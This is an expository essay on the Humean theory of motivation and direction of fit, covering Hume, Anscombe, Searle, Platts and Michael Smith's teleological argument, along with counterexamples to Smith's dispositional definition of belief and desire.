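# Direction of Fit and the Argument That Beliefs Alone Cannot Motivate

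## What do the Humean theory and "direction of fit" say?

When someone walks to the shop because there is no milk in the house, we usually explain the walk by saying that she wants some milk and believes that going to the shop is a way to get it. Philosophers call this kind of belief a means-end belief. The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, generalises from cases like this. According to the theory, only a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, moves an agent to act, and the desire and the belief are distinct states. "Direction of fit" names a difference that many philosophers see between the two. A belief should match how things are, whereas things should come to match a desire. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, the philosopher Michael Smith (1987) used direction of fit to argue for the Humean theory, and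 much of the later literature is about whether he was justified in doing so.

The milk example comes from *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do* (Gibbons 2009). Someone who knows that the milk has run out but doesn't want any more may well stay at home, and reasonably, so it seems that she needs a desire as well as the belief to motivate her. Gibbons also lists other beliefs that might motivate her instead of a desire: that she ought to get milk, that getting it would be good, and that she will want it tomorrow even though she doesn't want it today. Humeans deny that any of these would make her go out for milk without a desire. Both sides agree that desires often explain what people do, but they disagree about whether anything else could explain it in the same way.

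### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never motivate action or oppose passion in directing the will. "Passion" here includes desires as well as emotions. Some reasoning, he says, concerns only relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and it affects conduct only when somebody already has a use for the answer. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. All other reasoning traces causes and effects. The prospect of pleasure or pain from an object makes us drawn or averse to it, the feeling spreads to whatever is connected with it, and reasoning discovers the connections. If we were indifferent to both the causes and the effects, learning how they were connected would not move us. Hume concludes that the impulse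 "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it".

Hume infers from this that reason alone cannot oppose a passion. To hold a passion back, reason would have to supply an opposing impulse, and anything able to supply that impulse could also have produced an action by itself. He therefore says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume adds another argument, which writers on direction of fit look back to. He says that a passion has no "representative quality" and is not a copy of anything. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to a further object than his thirst or his being over five feet tall does. Because a passion represents nothing, it cannot misrepresent anything, and so it cannot conflict with truth or reason. As it stands this is hard to believe, since people are angry at someone about something, and a desire for milk is surely about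 milk. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe talk of direction of fit as the most influential modern version of Hume's claim. The modern version has the clear advantage of letting desires have content. The belief that there is milk in the fridge and the desire that there be milk in the fridge can have the same content and still differ in how they relate to the fridge.

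On Hume's view, beliefs can still help to start or end desires. He grants that he may want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and that he stops wanting it once someone convinces him it isn't. In an example from Qu's *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, a desire for sweet things and the belief that ice cream is sweet together produce a desire for ice cream. But Hume denies that reasoning can produce a desire with no passion among its sources.

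An obvious difficulty for the Humean theory is that reason sometimes seems to motivate us against our desires. Qu describes a student who reluctantly stays in to revise for a test when she could be at a party. She feels drawn to the party and not to her books, and it seems to her that she is working because of reason. Hume answers that we mistake calm desires for reason because both produce little emotion. Calm desires are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling", and his examples include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good.

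It is fair to ask whether calm passions are a discovery about people or a device for saving the theory. Qu cites two Hume scholars, Rachel Cohon and Barry Stroud, who find the evidence for them inadequate. If the only sign of the student's calm desire is the revising it is meant to explain, a rationalist can just as reasonably attribute the revising to reason. Qu replies that Hume wrote of little emotion, not none, so introspection may provide some evidence of them. Many modern Humeans instead define a desire by what it does, regardless of how it feels. They then don't need to find a feeling in the student, but Qu sees a drawback: if a desire is simply whatever sets the goal of an action, the theory is true by definition, and a rationalist can accept it and still say that reason is one of the desires.

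### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Smith states the Humean theory as a claim about reasons, and "reason" has more than one sense. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of standing on somebody's foot. You have a normative reason to get off, because you are hurting him. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. But you stay where you are, because you want to hurt him and believe that this hurts. That desire and belief make up your motivating reason, which in Smith's usage is the psychological state that explains why an agent acts. Holton notes that there may be further psychological explanations that are neither kind of reason. For example, you might have decided to start with his foot because you were drunk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons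 for Action* draws the main contrast between what it calls justifying and explanatory reasons. Its example is Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and hopes to destroy them. His hatred and hope explain what he is doing but do not justify it.

A person can also have a normative reason without a motivating one. Gibbons discusses a case in which Smith imagines himself wanting to buy a Picasso and standing in front of one without knowing it. Smith concludes that he has a normative reason to buy the painting, though the case is set up so that he has no motivating one. He also calls buying it a requirement of rationality. Gibbons objects, with some justice, that it is highly irrational to pay the price of a Picasso for a picture that doesn't interest you. This objection counts against describing normative reasons as requirements of rationality, but not against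 the distinction between what favours an action and what moves someone to do it. The Humean theory is only about what moves people, so a Humean can hold that people have normative reasons to do things they have no desire to do.

### Smith's two principles

According to Smith's strong principle, a state R is an agent's motivating reason to φ at a given time if and only if R consists of a desire to ψ and a belief that φ-ing would be a way to ψ, suitably related to each other. The Greek letters stand for actions; in the milk case, φ is going to the shop and ψ is getting milk. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, explains "suitably related" as meaning that the agent has put the desire and the belief together. A man might want milk and know that going to the shop would get him some, yet never connect the two.

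Smith's weaker principle is that an agent has a motivating reason to φ only if she has some such desire and some such belief. It does not specify what the reason consists of. Suppose that a woman's belief that she promised to bring milk is what moves her, and that a desire to bring milk merely accompanies it. The weaker principle would still hold, because she has both the desire and the means-end belief. The strong principle would be false, because her reason would not consist of that desire and means-end belief. The strong principle therefore entails the weaker one, but not vice versa. Sinhababu reports that Smith regards the strong principle as the crucial one.

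Sinhababu thinks Smith's principle is too strong in one respect and too weak in another. On Smith's principle, someone who wants to move his hand, and moves it, must believe that by moving his hand he would move his hand. It is doubtful that such a trivial belief explains anything, so Sinhababu treats desire as necessary for action and leaves open whether belief always is.

Sinhababu's other, more important complaint is that neither of Smith's principles limits where desires come from. Smith holds that if a rational person believes she would want something if she were fully rational, that belief can give her a new desire for it. Sinhababu thinks this makes reason far more than a slave, since it could then "raise an army of new desires" against the old ones. He therefore adds a condition to the theory, that reasoning can change a desire only if some desire is already among its premises. A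 motivated desire is one that an agent has because of some reason or judgment, unlike one that simply arises, such as hunger. Smith's principles allow a belief alone to produce a motivated desire, but Sinhababu's condition rules this out when the belief works through reasoning, and on this point he is plainly closer to Hume.

### What counts as a desire

People often do things they have no desire to do, in the ordinary sense of the word, such as going to the dentist or revising for tests. If "desire" is used in this narrow sense, to mean a craving or a felt inclination, the Humean theory is plainly false. Humeans therefore use the word in a broad sense, to mean what Donald Davidson, the American philosopher of action, called a "pro-attitude". This is any state that inclines an agent towards something, including wishes, urges, hopes and values. Bernard Williams, who wrote influentially on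 reasons for action, used "desire" about as broadly. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, quotes him as counting "patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and various projects" among the things the word can cover.

Holton observes that Smith responds to worries about hopes and wishes by restating his theory in terms of pro-attitudes, and warns that this move needs care. If a state counts as a pro-attitude merely because it got someone to act, every action has a pro-attitude behind it. For the theory to be worth arguing over, desires must have features that some other motivating state could conceivably lack. Holton's candidates for such a state include intentions, which we can control in a way that we can't control desires. He also raises the case of a man who switches on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. It sounds odd to say that the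 man wanted the radios on, which suggests that feeling may have more to do with desire than Smith allows.

The claim that belief and desire are "distinct existences", Hume's phrase, means that having one does not guarantee having the other. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, cites a more exact version from Mark van Roojen, which requires that the presence of a belief not entail the desire and that the desire not be part of what makes up the belief. Beliefs may still cause desires, and desires may still bias beliefs. Sinhababu supports the claim by pointing out that two people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently if they want different things, and that two people with the same desires may act very differently if their beliefs differ. This is hard to deny for beliefs about where to buy milk. It is less clear that two people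 could both sincerely believe that they ought to visit a sick friend, and share all their other beliefs, while one of them felt no inclination to go. Opponents of the theory base their case on beliefs of that sort.

This matters to moral philosophers because, if moral judgments are beliefs and beliefs alone cannot move us, they need to explain how judging an action to be right so regularly moves people to do it. Sinhababu keeps the Humean theory and denies that moral judgments are beliefs that can motivate on their own. Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, instead rejects the Humean theory and maintains that moral knowledge moves us.

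### From a shopping list to the mind

Smith's case for desire rests on the thought that acting for a reason involves having a goal, and that a goal is a state the world must fit. Philosophers usually trace the idea of such a state to a passage in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might end up identical. But suppose the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine. Changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would not correct the mistake, because, in Anscombe's words, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". If the detective wrote down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the man wrote his own list, as an expression of intention, or his wife wrote it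 for him, as an order.

Anscombe's passage compares a list with a record, and she says where the mistake lies in each case. She doesn't mention desires. She also includes an easily missed condition, that the mistake is in the performance if the mismatch, "and this alone", constitutes a mistake. She had in mind cases where something else has gone wrong. Gibbons recalls her example of someone going round Oxford with a list that includes shark tackle, which no shop there sells. In that case the fault is in the list. A record that disagrees with the purchases is always mistaken, so the two cases are not symmetrical even in the original passage.

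Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that Anscombe was comparing mistakes in judgment with mistakes in performance, not belief with desire. A performance is an event, whereas a desire is a state of mind. Someone who has an unwelcome desire to commit murder out of curiosity, but doesn't act on it, has made no mistake in performance. He could make one only if he had decided to commit the murder. This seems right as an account of what Anscombe wrote, though the contrast between belief and desire could still be sound even if it isn't in the passage that prompted it.

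The phrase "direction of fit" is older than *Intention*. J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher of language, used it in 1953 for a narrower matter, the difference between fitting a name to an item and fitting an item to a name. In the 1970s the American philosopher John Searle, who credited Anscombe with the idea, applied it to speech acts generally. An assertion succeeds when its words match the world, while an order succeeds when someone obeys it and so makes the world match the words.

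Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) applied the distinction to the mind and explained it in terms of "responsibility" for fitting. If my belief is false, the belief is at fault, and I can correct the situation by changing it. If my desire is unfulfilled, I can't correct the situation by changing the desire, and the fault is, "so to speak", the world's. In Searle's analogy, Cinderella in a shoe shop takes her foot as given and looks for a shoe to fit it, while the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot.

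Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, doubts that any of this explains much. Suppose that one person wants it to rain tomorrow, another believes that it will, and the day stays dry. In both cases, the world doesn't match the person's state of mind. We could say that the believer is responsible for the mismatch in the case of belief, and the world in the case of desire, but Searle left "responsibility" unanalysed, and we would need to know what it means when applied to the world.

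The usual labels are also easy to misread. Belief has "mind-to-world" fit, meaning that the mind should match the world, and desire has the reverse, "world-to-mind" fit. Frost points out that anyone thinking of causes will naturally read the labels backwards, because in desire the mind acts on the world. Holton's lecture notes do label the direction of desire "mind-world".

### Platts's wording, taken literally

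The version that Smith and others quote comes from Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979), which put the contrast in terms of belief and desire and credited it to Anscombe. Platts wrote that beliefs aim at the true, that falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and that we should discard false beliefs. Desires, he wrote, aim at realisation, and a desire is not defective just because its content has not come about; "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit our desires, not vice versa". As Frost mentions, and as Sobel and Copp also mention, Platts did not endorse this view. He worried that all desires involve elements of belief, in which case no desire would fall cleanly on one side of the contrast.

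Some of this is literally true. The belief that there is milk in the fridge is true, and the desire that there be milk in the fridge is fulfilled, exactly when there is milk in the fridge. "Fit" can mean just this match, but a match has no direction, because if the belief matches the fridge, the fridge also matches the belief. It is also literally true that a false belief is mistaken, that an unfulfilled desire need not be, and that a person should generally give up a belief she finds to be false. Platts's phrasing needs a small correction here because, as Frost observes, a particular belief cannot alter itself to fit the facts. Its content makes it the belief it is, so the believer instead drops it and takes up another.

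"Aim" is a figure of speech, because beliefs and desires don't aim at things in the sense that people do. The claim that the world should change to fit our desires is the most figurative. Gibbons remarks that, read literally, it would oblige the world to satisfy our every whim, including whims that conflict. If I want rain and none falls, there is no mistake in the weather. Frost compares the claim to the complaint of someone who has gained weight and insists that last year's jeans ought to fit.

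The claim that people should change the world to fit their desires at least makes sense, because it puts the obligation on the agent instead of the world, but it is false as a general rule. Nobody should act on a desire to murder, and Gibbons adds that when what you want is well out of reach, it is often better to try to change the desire. Presumably Platts meant "crudely" to cover cases like these, a qualification he did not need for belief.

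Without the metaphors, direction of fit concerns which changes when a state of mind and the world don't match. On a dispositional account, the answer depends on what beliefs and desires tend to do in that situation, while on a normative account it depends on what ought to happen, or what would be rational. Smith chose a dispositional account.

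## How does the teleological argument run?

Smith published his argument for the Humean theory in 1987 and repeated it in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Philosophers call it the teleological argument, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, because it starts from the fact that people act in order to achieve things. Slightly reworded, it runs as follows:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
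2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.
4. Therefore, to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to desire.

Bromwich prints the third line as the conclusion. This must be a slip, because neither earlier line mentions desire, so the third cannot follow from them. Smith needs it as a premise, and he supports it with an account of what desires are.

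### What follows from the premises

The argument is valid, provided that "a state that the world must fit" means the same thing both times. How strong the conclusion is depends on how we read "is". If the premises mean only that everyone with a motivating reason has a goal, that everyone with a goal is in a state the world must fit, and that everyone in such a state has a desire, then nobody has a motivating reason without having a desire. But this would be true even if the desire merely accompanied whatever moved the person, so it gives Smith no more than part of his weaker principle. Smith intends a stronger reading, on which having a goal is part of what it is to have a motivating reason, and having the goal is the same thing as having the desire. The argument then makes the desire part of the reason, as his strong principle requires.

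The strong principle also requires a means-end belief, which none of the premises mentions. Humeans fill the gap, Proctor explains, by saying that what someone wants and her belief about how to get it are together enough to explain what she did. He doubts that we always need the belief. A tennis player who learned by imitating others may know how to return a serve without having any beliefs about the movements she makes. And if doing one thing always required a belief that some other action was a way to do it, that other action would require a further belief, and so on without end, so people must simply know how to do some things. This seems right, but as Proctor accepts, it does not undermine the main Humean claim about desire.

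### Why reasons might involve goals, and goals desires

A teleological explanation of an action states the agent's purpose in doing it. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) uses his own typing as an example. He is tapping the keys of his laptop because he wants to write an introduction to his collected essays and believes that tapping the keys will lead to one. Too much coffee might explain why his hands shook as he typed, but the shaking would have no purpose, so the coffee would not be a motivating reason. Smith considers it a truism that every action has a motivating reason, because having one is what makes something an action. When he first gave the argument, he left open whether such reasons are also causes.

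"Goal" can mean, narrowly, a result that someone is trying to bring about. Russ Shafer-Landau, a moral philosopher whose objection Proctor takes up, points out that people who act from duty, or because they think an action worth doing in itself, may have no such result in mind. Someone might tell the truth because honesty requires it, without trying to produce any result. Proctor concludes that the premise is false on the narrow reading. He also thinks that, read this way, it begs the question, because it forces explanations of action into a means-end form that opponents of the Humean theory reject. He accepts the premise if a goal can be any purpose, including just doing the thing in question, and it seems best to read Smith this way. But it is then less obvious that having a goal is a matter of desire. A rationalist will say that believing that honesty requires something can by itself give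 a person a purpose.

On this argument, having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, because goals persist when we learn that they haven't been met. A woman whose goal is to have milk in the house doesn't abandon it when she finds that there is none, since the lack of milk gives her something to do. If her goal were like a belief, she would drop it once she saw that there was no milk.

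Smith must still show that a state of this sort is a desire. He uses "desire" in the broad sense, but if he defined it as whatever sets a person's goals, his theory would be true by definition. The philosopher G. F. Schueler, whom Proctor cites, observes that the argument has to use two distinct kinds of state to explain what it is for an action to have a goal. Smith therefore needs an account of desire that someone could accept without already being a Humean.

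### Why Smith does not treat desires as feelings

Smith rejects the familiar view that a desire is a feeling, something like a pang. If this view were right, the argument would fail, because people pursue many of their goals without feeling anything in particular. His three reasons for rejecting it concern how desires feel, how we know about them and what they are about.

Some desires, such as hunger, may have to involve a feeling, but others involve one only sometimes or never. Even hunger is not a clear case. Holton asks whether the feeling goes away when a hungry person is distracted, or whether she just stops noticing it, as soldiers sometimes fail to notice their wounds. People can also be wrong about what they want. A woman might sincerely deny that she wants her brother's approval and yet arrange much of her life to get it, which would be hard to understand if the desire were a feeling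 she could simply notice. Finally, a desire is a desire that something be the case, and a pang by itself has no such content.

Smith's alternative builds on Hume's remark that we know the calm passions by their effects. According to Smith, to desire something is to have a set of dispositions to act, each of which depends on the person's other desires and her beliefs about means. Someone who wants milk is disposed to go to the shop if she believes it is open and to knock on a neighbour's door if she believes it is shut. What a desire is for depends on what it disposes the person to do, and hers is for milk because both actions are ways of getting milk. Smith can allow that a desire involves feelings when one of its dispositions is to produce them. He can also explain how someone could be wrong about her desires, since she could be wrong about what she is disposed to do.

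Proctor reports that the philosopher Alexander Miller has applied Smith's own tests to the dispositional account. Miller knows immediately that he wants to finish his book by the weekend, without working out how he would behave in various circumstances. Proctor replies that people can often find out their dispositions by imagining a situation, so this objection is inconclusive. He is more impressed by Miller's objection about content. Endlessly many actions might, in some circumstances, be a way to quench one's thirst, and it is hard to see how a finite person could have a separate disposition for each, or how anyone else could know that she did. But she may not need separate dispositions, because a single disposition to do whatever she believes will quench her thirst would cover every case. This reply assumes that we already understand what her beliefs are about, so Smith's account of what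 desires are for is at best incomplete.

Holton suspects that Smith has dismissed feelings too quickly. He recalls Anscombe's example of a man who says, for no apparent reason, that he wants a pin. When you hand him one, he thanks you, says his wish is gratified and puts it down. The man was disposed to get a pin, but we hesitate to agree that he wanted one. Holton suggests that a desire may have to involve some pleasure, perhaps in looking forward to its satisfaction. If so, Smith's dispositions would not be enough for desire in the ordinary sense, although they might still be enough for a pro-attitude.

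### Smith's definition of direction of fit

With this account of desire, Smith can replace the metaphor of a state that the world "must" fit with a description of how beliefs and desires respond to contrary perceptions. Let *p* be any proposition, for example that there is milk in the house. In the wording that Gibbons quotes, a belief that *p* "tends to go out of existence" when the person has a perception that not *p*, while a desire that *p* "tends to endure" and disposes her to make *p* true.

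So a desire must both persist and dispose the person to act. Persisting is not enough, because an idle daydream may persist without disposing anyone to act on it. The definition contains no "ought", so it no longer implies that the world should match our desires. Smith rightly calls it very rough and somewhat simplified, since Gibbons and others have found beliefs and desires that do not fit it.

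The milk example illustrates the argument. A woman opens the fridge and sees that it is empty. If she believed that there was milk in the house, she stops believing it. She then walks to the shop so that there will be milk in the house, which means that she has a goal. She kept this goal when she saw the empty fridge, and it disposes her to get some milk, so it is a state that the world must fit in Smith's sense. According to Smith, being in that state is desiring that there be milk in the house. Her motivating reason for walking to the shop therefore includes a desire.

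It also includes her belief that going to the shop is a way to get milk. If she arrives to find that the shop has closed down, she will stop believing that she can get milk there, but she will still want milk and may try somewhere else. This difference in how the belief and the goal respond to the same discovery is the most persuasive feature of Smith's picture.

### The argument in nine steps

A longer reconstruction sets the argument out in nine steps. It begins in the same place, with motivating reasons and goals, but then adds that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit, that their functional roles explain this difference, and that each has the role Smith's definition gives it. Holton explains that by a functional role Smith means a set of dispositions. The reconstruction also defines having a goal in terms of dispositions. To have *p* as a goal is to be in a state that tends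 to persist when the person perceives that not *p*, and that disposes her to bring *p* about.

The longer version is better mainly because it includes an assumption missing from Smith's three premises, that no state has both directions of fit. Suppose a moral belief could disappear when someone discovered that it was false, as beliefs do, and could also give her a goal. She would then have a goal without any desire distinct from her beliefs. Smith rejects such states as incoherent, and unless he can exclude them, the argument does not support the Humean claim that belief and desire are distinct.

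The longer version has its own gap, however. It claims that a person with a goal is in a state with the direction of fit characteristic of desires, and infers that she has a desire. But even if every desire has this direction of fit, other states might have it too. An intention to buy milk persists when someone sees that the fridge is empty, and it disposes her to go to the shop. Holton thinks that intentions differ from desires. Excluding states with both directions of fit doesn't help, because an intention might have only this one. Smith's shorter version closes the gap because its third premise counts every state that the world must fit as a desire. But that premise is plausible only if "desire" is broad enough to include intentions.

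### What the argument leaves open

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) looks back on his book after thirty years. He still thinks the central problem about the nature of morality is how to reconcile the Humean theory with two other claims, that morality is objective and that moral judgments have some necessary connection with motivation. He wants to keep all three, and can hope to only because the teleological argument proves much less than Hume believed about reason and desire. If it succeeds, it shows that having a motivating reason requires a desire, but it can still be true that desires are open to rational criticism and that beliefs produce them.

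Smith thinks some intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake, are open to reasoned criticism. He takes from Bernard Williams the idea that a person is at fault if she does not intrinsically desire something that she would intrinsically desire if she vividly imagined it. Smith explains this fault as a kind of incoherence. If the thought of an outcome pleases someone because of what the outcome is like in itself, she ought also to be disposed to bring it about when she believes she can. He adds that a person's intrinsic desires can be not general enough, or fail to form a coherent and unified set.

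*The Moral Problem* went much further, proposing that all possible agents whose desires were immune to such criticism would want the same things. Smith now thinks that his defence of this proposal failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who have carefully considered each other's arguments. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, so their desires differ. To decide which of them, if either, started from credible premises, we would already have to know what ideal reasoners would want, which is what Smith was trying to establish. He now hopes to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. The failure does not damage the teleological argument, which concerns what moves people, not what they would want if they were ideal.

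The teleological argument also doesn't imply that someone's normative reasons depend on what she happens to want. Smith believes that if there are any moral facts, they give people reasons whatever their intrinsic desires are. Someone who thinks all normative reasons depend on desire needs a different argument for that view.

The teleological argument also allows beliefs to give rise to desires. Suppose a woman has no wish for milk today but goes to the shop because she believes that she will want some tomorrow. She has a goal today, so according to Smith she has a desire today, perhaps to have milk ready for the morning. Her belief about tomorrow may have given her this desire. Smith uses coherence to explain how a person can come to want something because she believes that she would want it if she were fully rational. Wanting it makes her psychology more coherent, and her capacity for coherence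 can produce the new desire without any prior desire to be coherent. In work with Jeanette Kennett, he explains some cases of self-control in the same way. A tempted person has certain thoughts or imagines certain things, and these bring her desires into line with her beliefs about her reasons. Having these thoughts is not an action, so Smith can deny that a desire must explain it.

These limits drew an early objection. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, Pettit (1987) complained that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides and had not settled it in the Humeans' favour. Smith describes his reply in the introduction to his collected essays. He had already rejected the proposal that some states are both belief-like and desire-like, and he answers that the suggestion that some desires might be beliefs about value differs from it only in terminology. He agrees that it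 is crucial whether beliefs cause and justify the desires that move us, but regards this as a separate question.

Smith is right that the questions are separate, but his reply gives his opponents much of what they wanted. Someone might think that believing she ought to visit a sick friend can make her want to visit him, without help from any earlier desire. She can still accept every line of the teleological argument. Sinhababu adds a condition to the Humean theory that rules out her view, so his stronger theory needs support that the teleological argument does not provide.

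### Desires in the background

People asked why they did something usually mention a fact rather than a state of mind. A man who stops to help a stranger will explain that the stranger was in trouble. He is unlikely to mention his desire to help people in trouble, and he may not have thought about it. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy and others after him therefore hold that motivating reasons are the considerations, such as the stranger's trouble, in light of which people act. If they are right, Smith's first premise is about the wrong thing.

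Smith's 2024 reply relies on "Backgrounding Desire", a 1990 paper in which he and Pettit discussed such cases. The helper attends to the fact that the stranger is in trouble, so this consideration is in the foreground of his deliberation. His desire to help people in trouble and his belief that he can help this one are in the background, and they cause him to act. Smith agrees to call the consideration motivating, but he insists that it motivates only because of its relation to that desire and belief. He therefore treats Dancy's view as an "addendum" to his own.

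A swindler might notice that the same stranger was in trouble and see an opportunity to rob him, so the stranger's trouble alone cannot explain what the helper did. A rationalist will agree that the two men must differ in some way, but may say that they differ in their beliefs, for instance about whether another person's trouble is a reason to help him. Backgrounding shows that a desire can motivate someone who is not thinking about it, but the teleological argument has to establish that there is always such a desire.

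Smith adds that only creatures capable of deliberation can have considerations in the foreground, so we need background desires and beliefs to explain what other animals do. His example in 2004 was a cat that meows at the door in the morning because she is hungry and wants food. In 2024 he counts any being as an agent if its behaviour is complex enough to call for explanation by intrinsic desires and means-end beliefs, including human infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps even some insects. These beings have motivating reasons but no normative ones, because in his view having a normative reason requires the ability to believe that one is open to criticism for not acting on it.

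Smith includes such simple animals because they have innate drives, which connect with their perception of their surroundings and their ability to move. He writes that these drives are "presumably" intrinsic desire and means-end belief in their most primitive form. That is plausible for an animal that keeps looking for food after one route is blocked, since its drive persists while the way it pursues food changes. It is much less plausible for an insect whose feeding movements follow automatically from the sight or smell of food. Such an insect could have a drive that links perception to movement without one state that sets the goal and another that represents the means.

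## Can direction of fit be defined by how beliefs and desires behave?

On Smith's definition, a belief tends to disappear when the person has a contrary perception, while a desire tends to endure and disposes her to act. The claims about enduring and about action can fail separately, since someone could have a belief that no contrary perception would shake, or want something without being at all disposed to pursue it. Philosophers have produced cases of both kinds, and those against the claim about enduring have been more damaging.

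### What makes a belief give way

A belief does not disappear because it is false. If a woman's flatmate finishes the milk while she is out, she goes on believing that there is some at home until she learns otherwise. Smith therefore needs a further state of mind, one that represents the fact to her. Sobel and Copp call this the introduced state, and they call the belief or desire that was already there the background state. We should be able to tell whether the background state is a belief or a desire by what happens to it when the introduced state arrives.

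Sobel and Copp present Smith with a dilemma about the introduced state. In their view, he can't use the idea of belief to explain what beliefs and desires are. So he can't say that a belief disappears when someone perceives that it is false, because anyone who perceives that a road is wet believes that it is wet. They think this is why he uses the odd phrase "a perception with the content that not p". A driver can have a perception with the content that the road is wet and still believe that it is dry, if she thinks the appearance is misleading. The phrase avoids the circularity, but it also seems to make the definition false. On a hot day, a dry road often looks as if it has puddles on it, and an experienced driver who sees this has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

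She would change her mind if she took the appearance to be accurate. But taking an appearance to be accurate is believing what it shows, so adding this condition would bring belief back into the definition.

A defender of Smith might insist that the driver must have at least a slight tendency to give up her belief, since otherwise it is hard to see what would make her perception a perception of a wet road. Sobel and Copp answer that experienced drivers have no such tendency, and they seem to be right. Her perception could still be of a wet road because of what such perceptions lead people in general to believe, including people who have never seen a mirage.

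### Stubborn believers and a fickle fan

In other cases the person does not think anything is wrong with the appearance. Fred sees enormous black clouds approaching and admits that it looks like rain, but he remains sure that it won't rain. Nicole is sure that God exists, although she allows that the problem of evil makes it appear otherwise. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and he won't let any appearance weaken his conviction. Sobel and Copp ask whether we must say that Fred and Nicole merely wish their claims were true, and that Jim does not believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

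Smith doesn't have to say that any of them has a desire, because on his definition a desire also disposes the person to act, and Fred is not trying to keep the rain away. But Fred's conviction then counts as neither a belief nor a desire, when it is plainly a belief. Nicole and Jim are weaker examples. Nicole is responding to an argument, not a perception, and it is unclear whether any perception could have the content that 2 + 2 is not 4. The mirage is the best counterexample, because the driver has a contrary perception and is right to ignore it.

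Desires can also disappear when Smith's definition requires them to endure. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but she changes teams often, apparently according to which is winning. When she sees the 49ers doing badly, she stops wanting them to do well. She did want this before, and did not merely believe that they would win. One might object that she really wants to support whichever team wins, but Sobel and Copp reply that she can satisfy that desire only by forming a desire that some particular team win.

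Smith suggested that betting behaviour might help account for some awkward desires, since someone who wants a thing should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery that offers it as a prize. Sobel and Copp object with the example of Sue, who wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a contest. A lottery that awarded the team the "win" would not give her that. People also want things they think nobody has the power to award.

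Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, describes a stranger case. Charlotte wants to watch a sport called bossaball again, but it appeals to her only because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. She would lose interest if she came to believe either that she would or that she wouldn't. Smithies uses the case against a theory that connects desire with pleasure, but it is also a counterexample to Smith's definition. Something similar happens in ordinary life when people fail to get a job and find, after a while, that they no longer want it.

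### Does "tends to" rescue the definition?

Smith said only that beliefs and desires tend to behave in these ways, and tendencies can have exceptions. Whether this helps depends on what has the tendency, which might be each individual belief. A glass packed in foam still tends to break when it falls, although the foam prevents it. Perhaps the driver's belief likewise tends to disappear, although her knowledge of mirages prevents it. But then Smith needs to say what can prevent a belief from disappearing. In this case it is the driver's belief that the puddles aren't real, so the list of exceptions has to mention belief, which makes the definition circular again.

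Alternatively, Smith might mean that most beliefs give way to contrary perceptions. That is surely true, but it doesn't help us classify a particular state of mind. We would have to know that Fred's conviction was a belief before we could treat it as an unusual one.

Sobel and Copp consider two repairs. One is to require that the perception be evidence that not p. For this to affect what someone believes, she must treat the perception as evidence. To do that, she must judge that it counts in favour of believing that not p, and this judgment is another belief.

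The other repair specifies only that the introduced state has the content that not p, and counts the background state as a belief if some state with this content tends to drive it out. This seems to separate beliefs from desires when those are the only states considered. Believing that not p tends to drive out the belief that p, but not the desire that p. Nor does a desire that not p always drive out the desire that p, since people often knowingly have conflicting desires. But the test has problems with other states of mind. A new desire not to visit Paris has some tendency to drive out an intention to visit Paris, so the test counts the intention as a belief, which it arguably is not. A settled contentment with never having seen Paris tends to drive out the desire to see it, so the test counts that desire as a belief too.

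A later reply, *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010), grants that Smith's dispositional definition is viciously circular because the state it introduces looks and functions like a belief. It recommends that Humeans interpret direction of fit normatively instead. Humeans may be reluctant to do so, because Kantians, who think that reason can move people by itself, can accept the normative interpretation too. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, treats an objection to Smith's analysis as standard and also turns to norms instead of defending the analysis.

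A more promising way to defend the definition is to add more dispositions. Sobel and Copp allow that beliefs and desires might differ in various roles, including their roles in inference, and note that Smith acknowledges this. Other roles help with the difficult cases. If Fred leaves his umbrella at home because he is sure that it won't rain, he is relying on a belief, whereas someone who merely wished for a dry day would probably take the umbrella. Jim relies on his belief about 2 + 2 whenever he counts his change. *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) goes further, concluding from the variety of roles that philosophers should abandon the metaphor because it makes them look for a single, fundamental contrast that they are unlikely to find.

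Adding roles also makes the circularity less worrying. Functionalists, who identify states of mind by their causes and effects, often define several states together. They describe how perceptions, beliefs, desires and intentions affect each other and what people do, then identify each state by its place in that pattern. This works only if the pattern is detailed enough to tell the states apart. Knowing that some states drive out others is not enough, because an intention to visit Paris and an intention not to tend to drive each other out, just as contradictory beliefs do.

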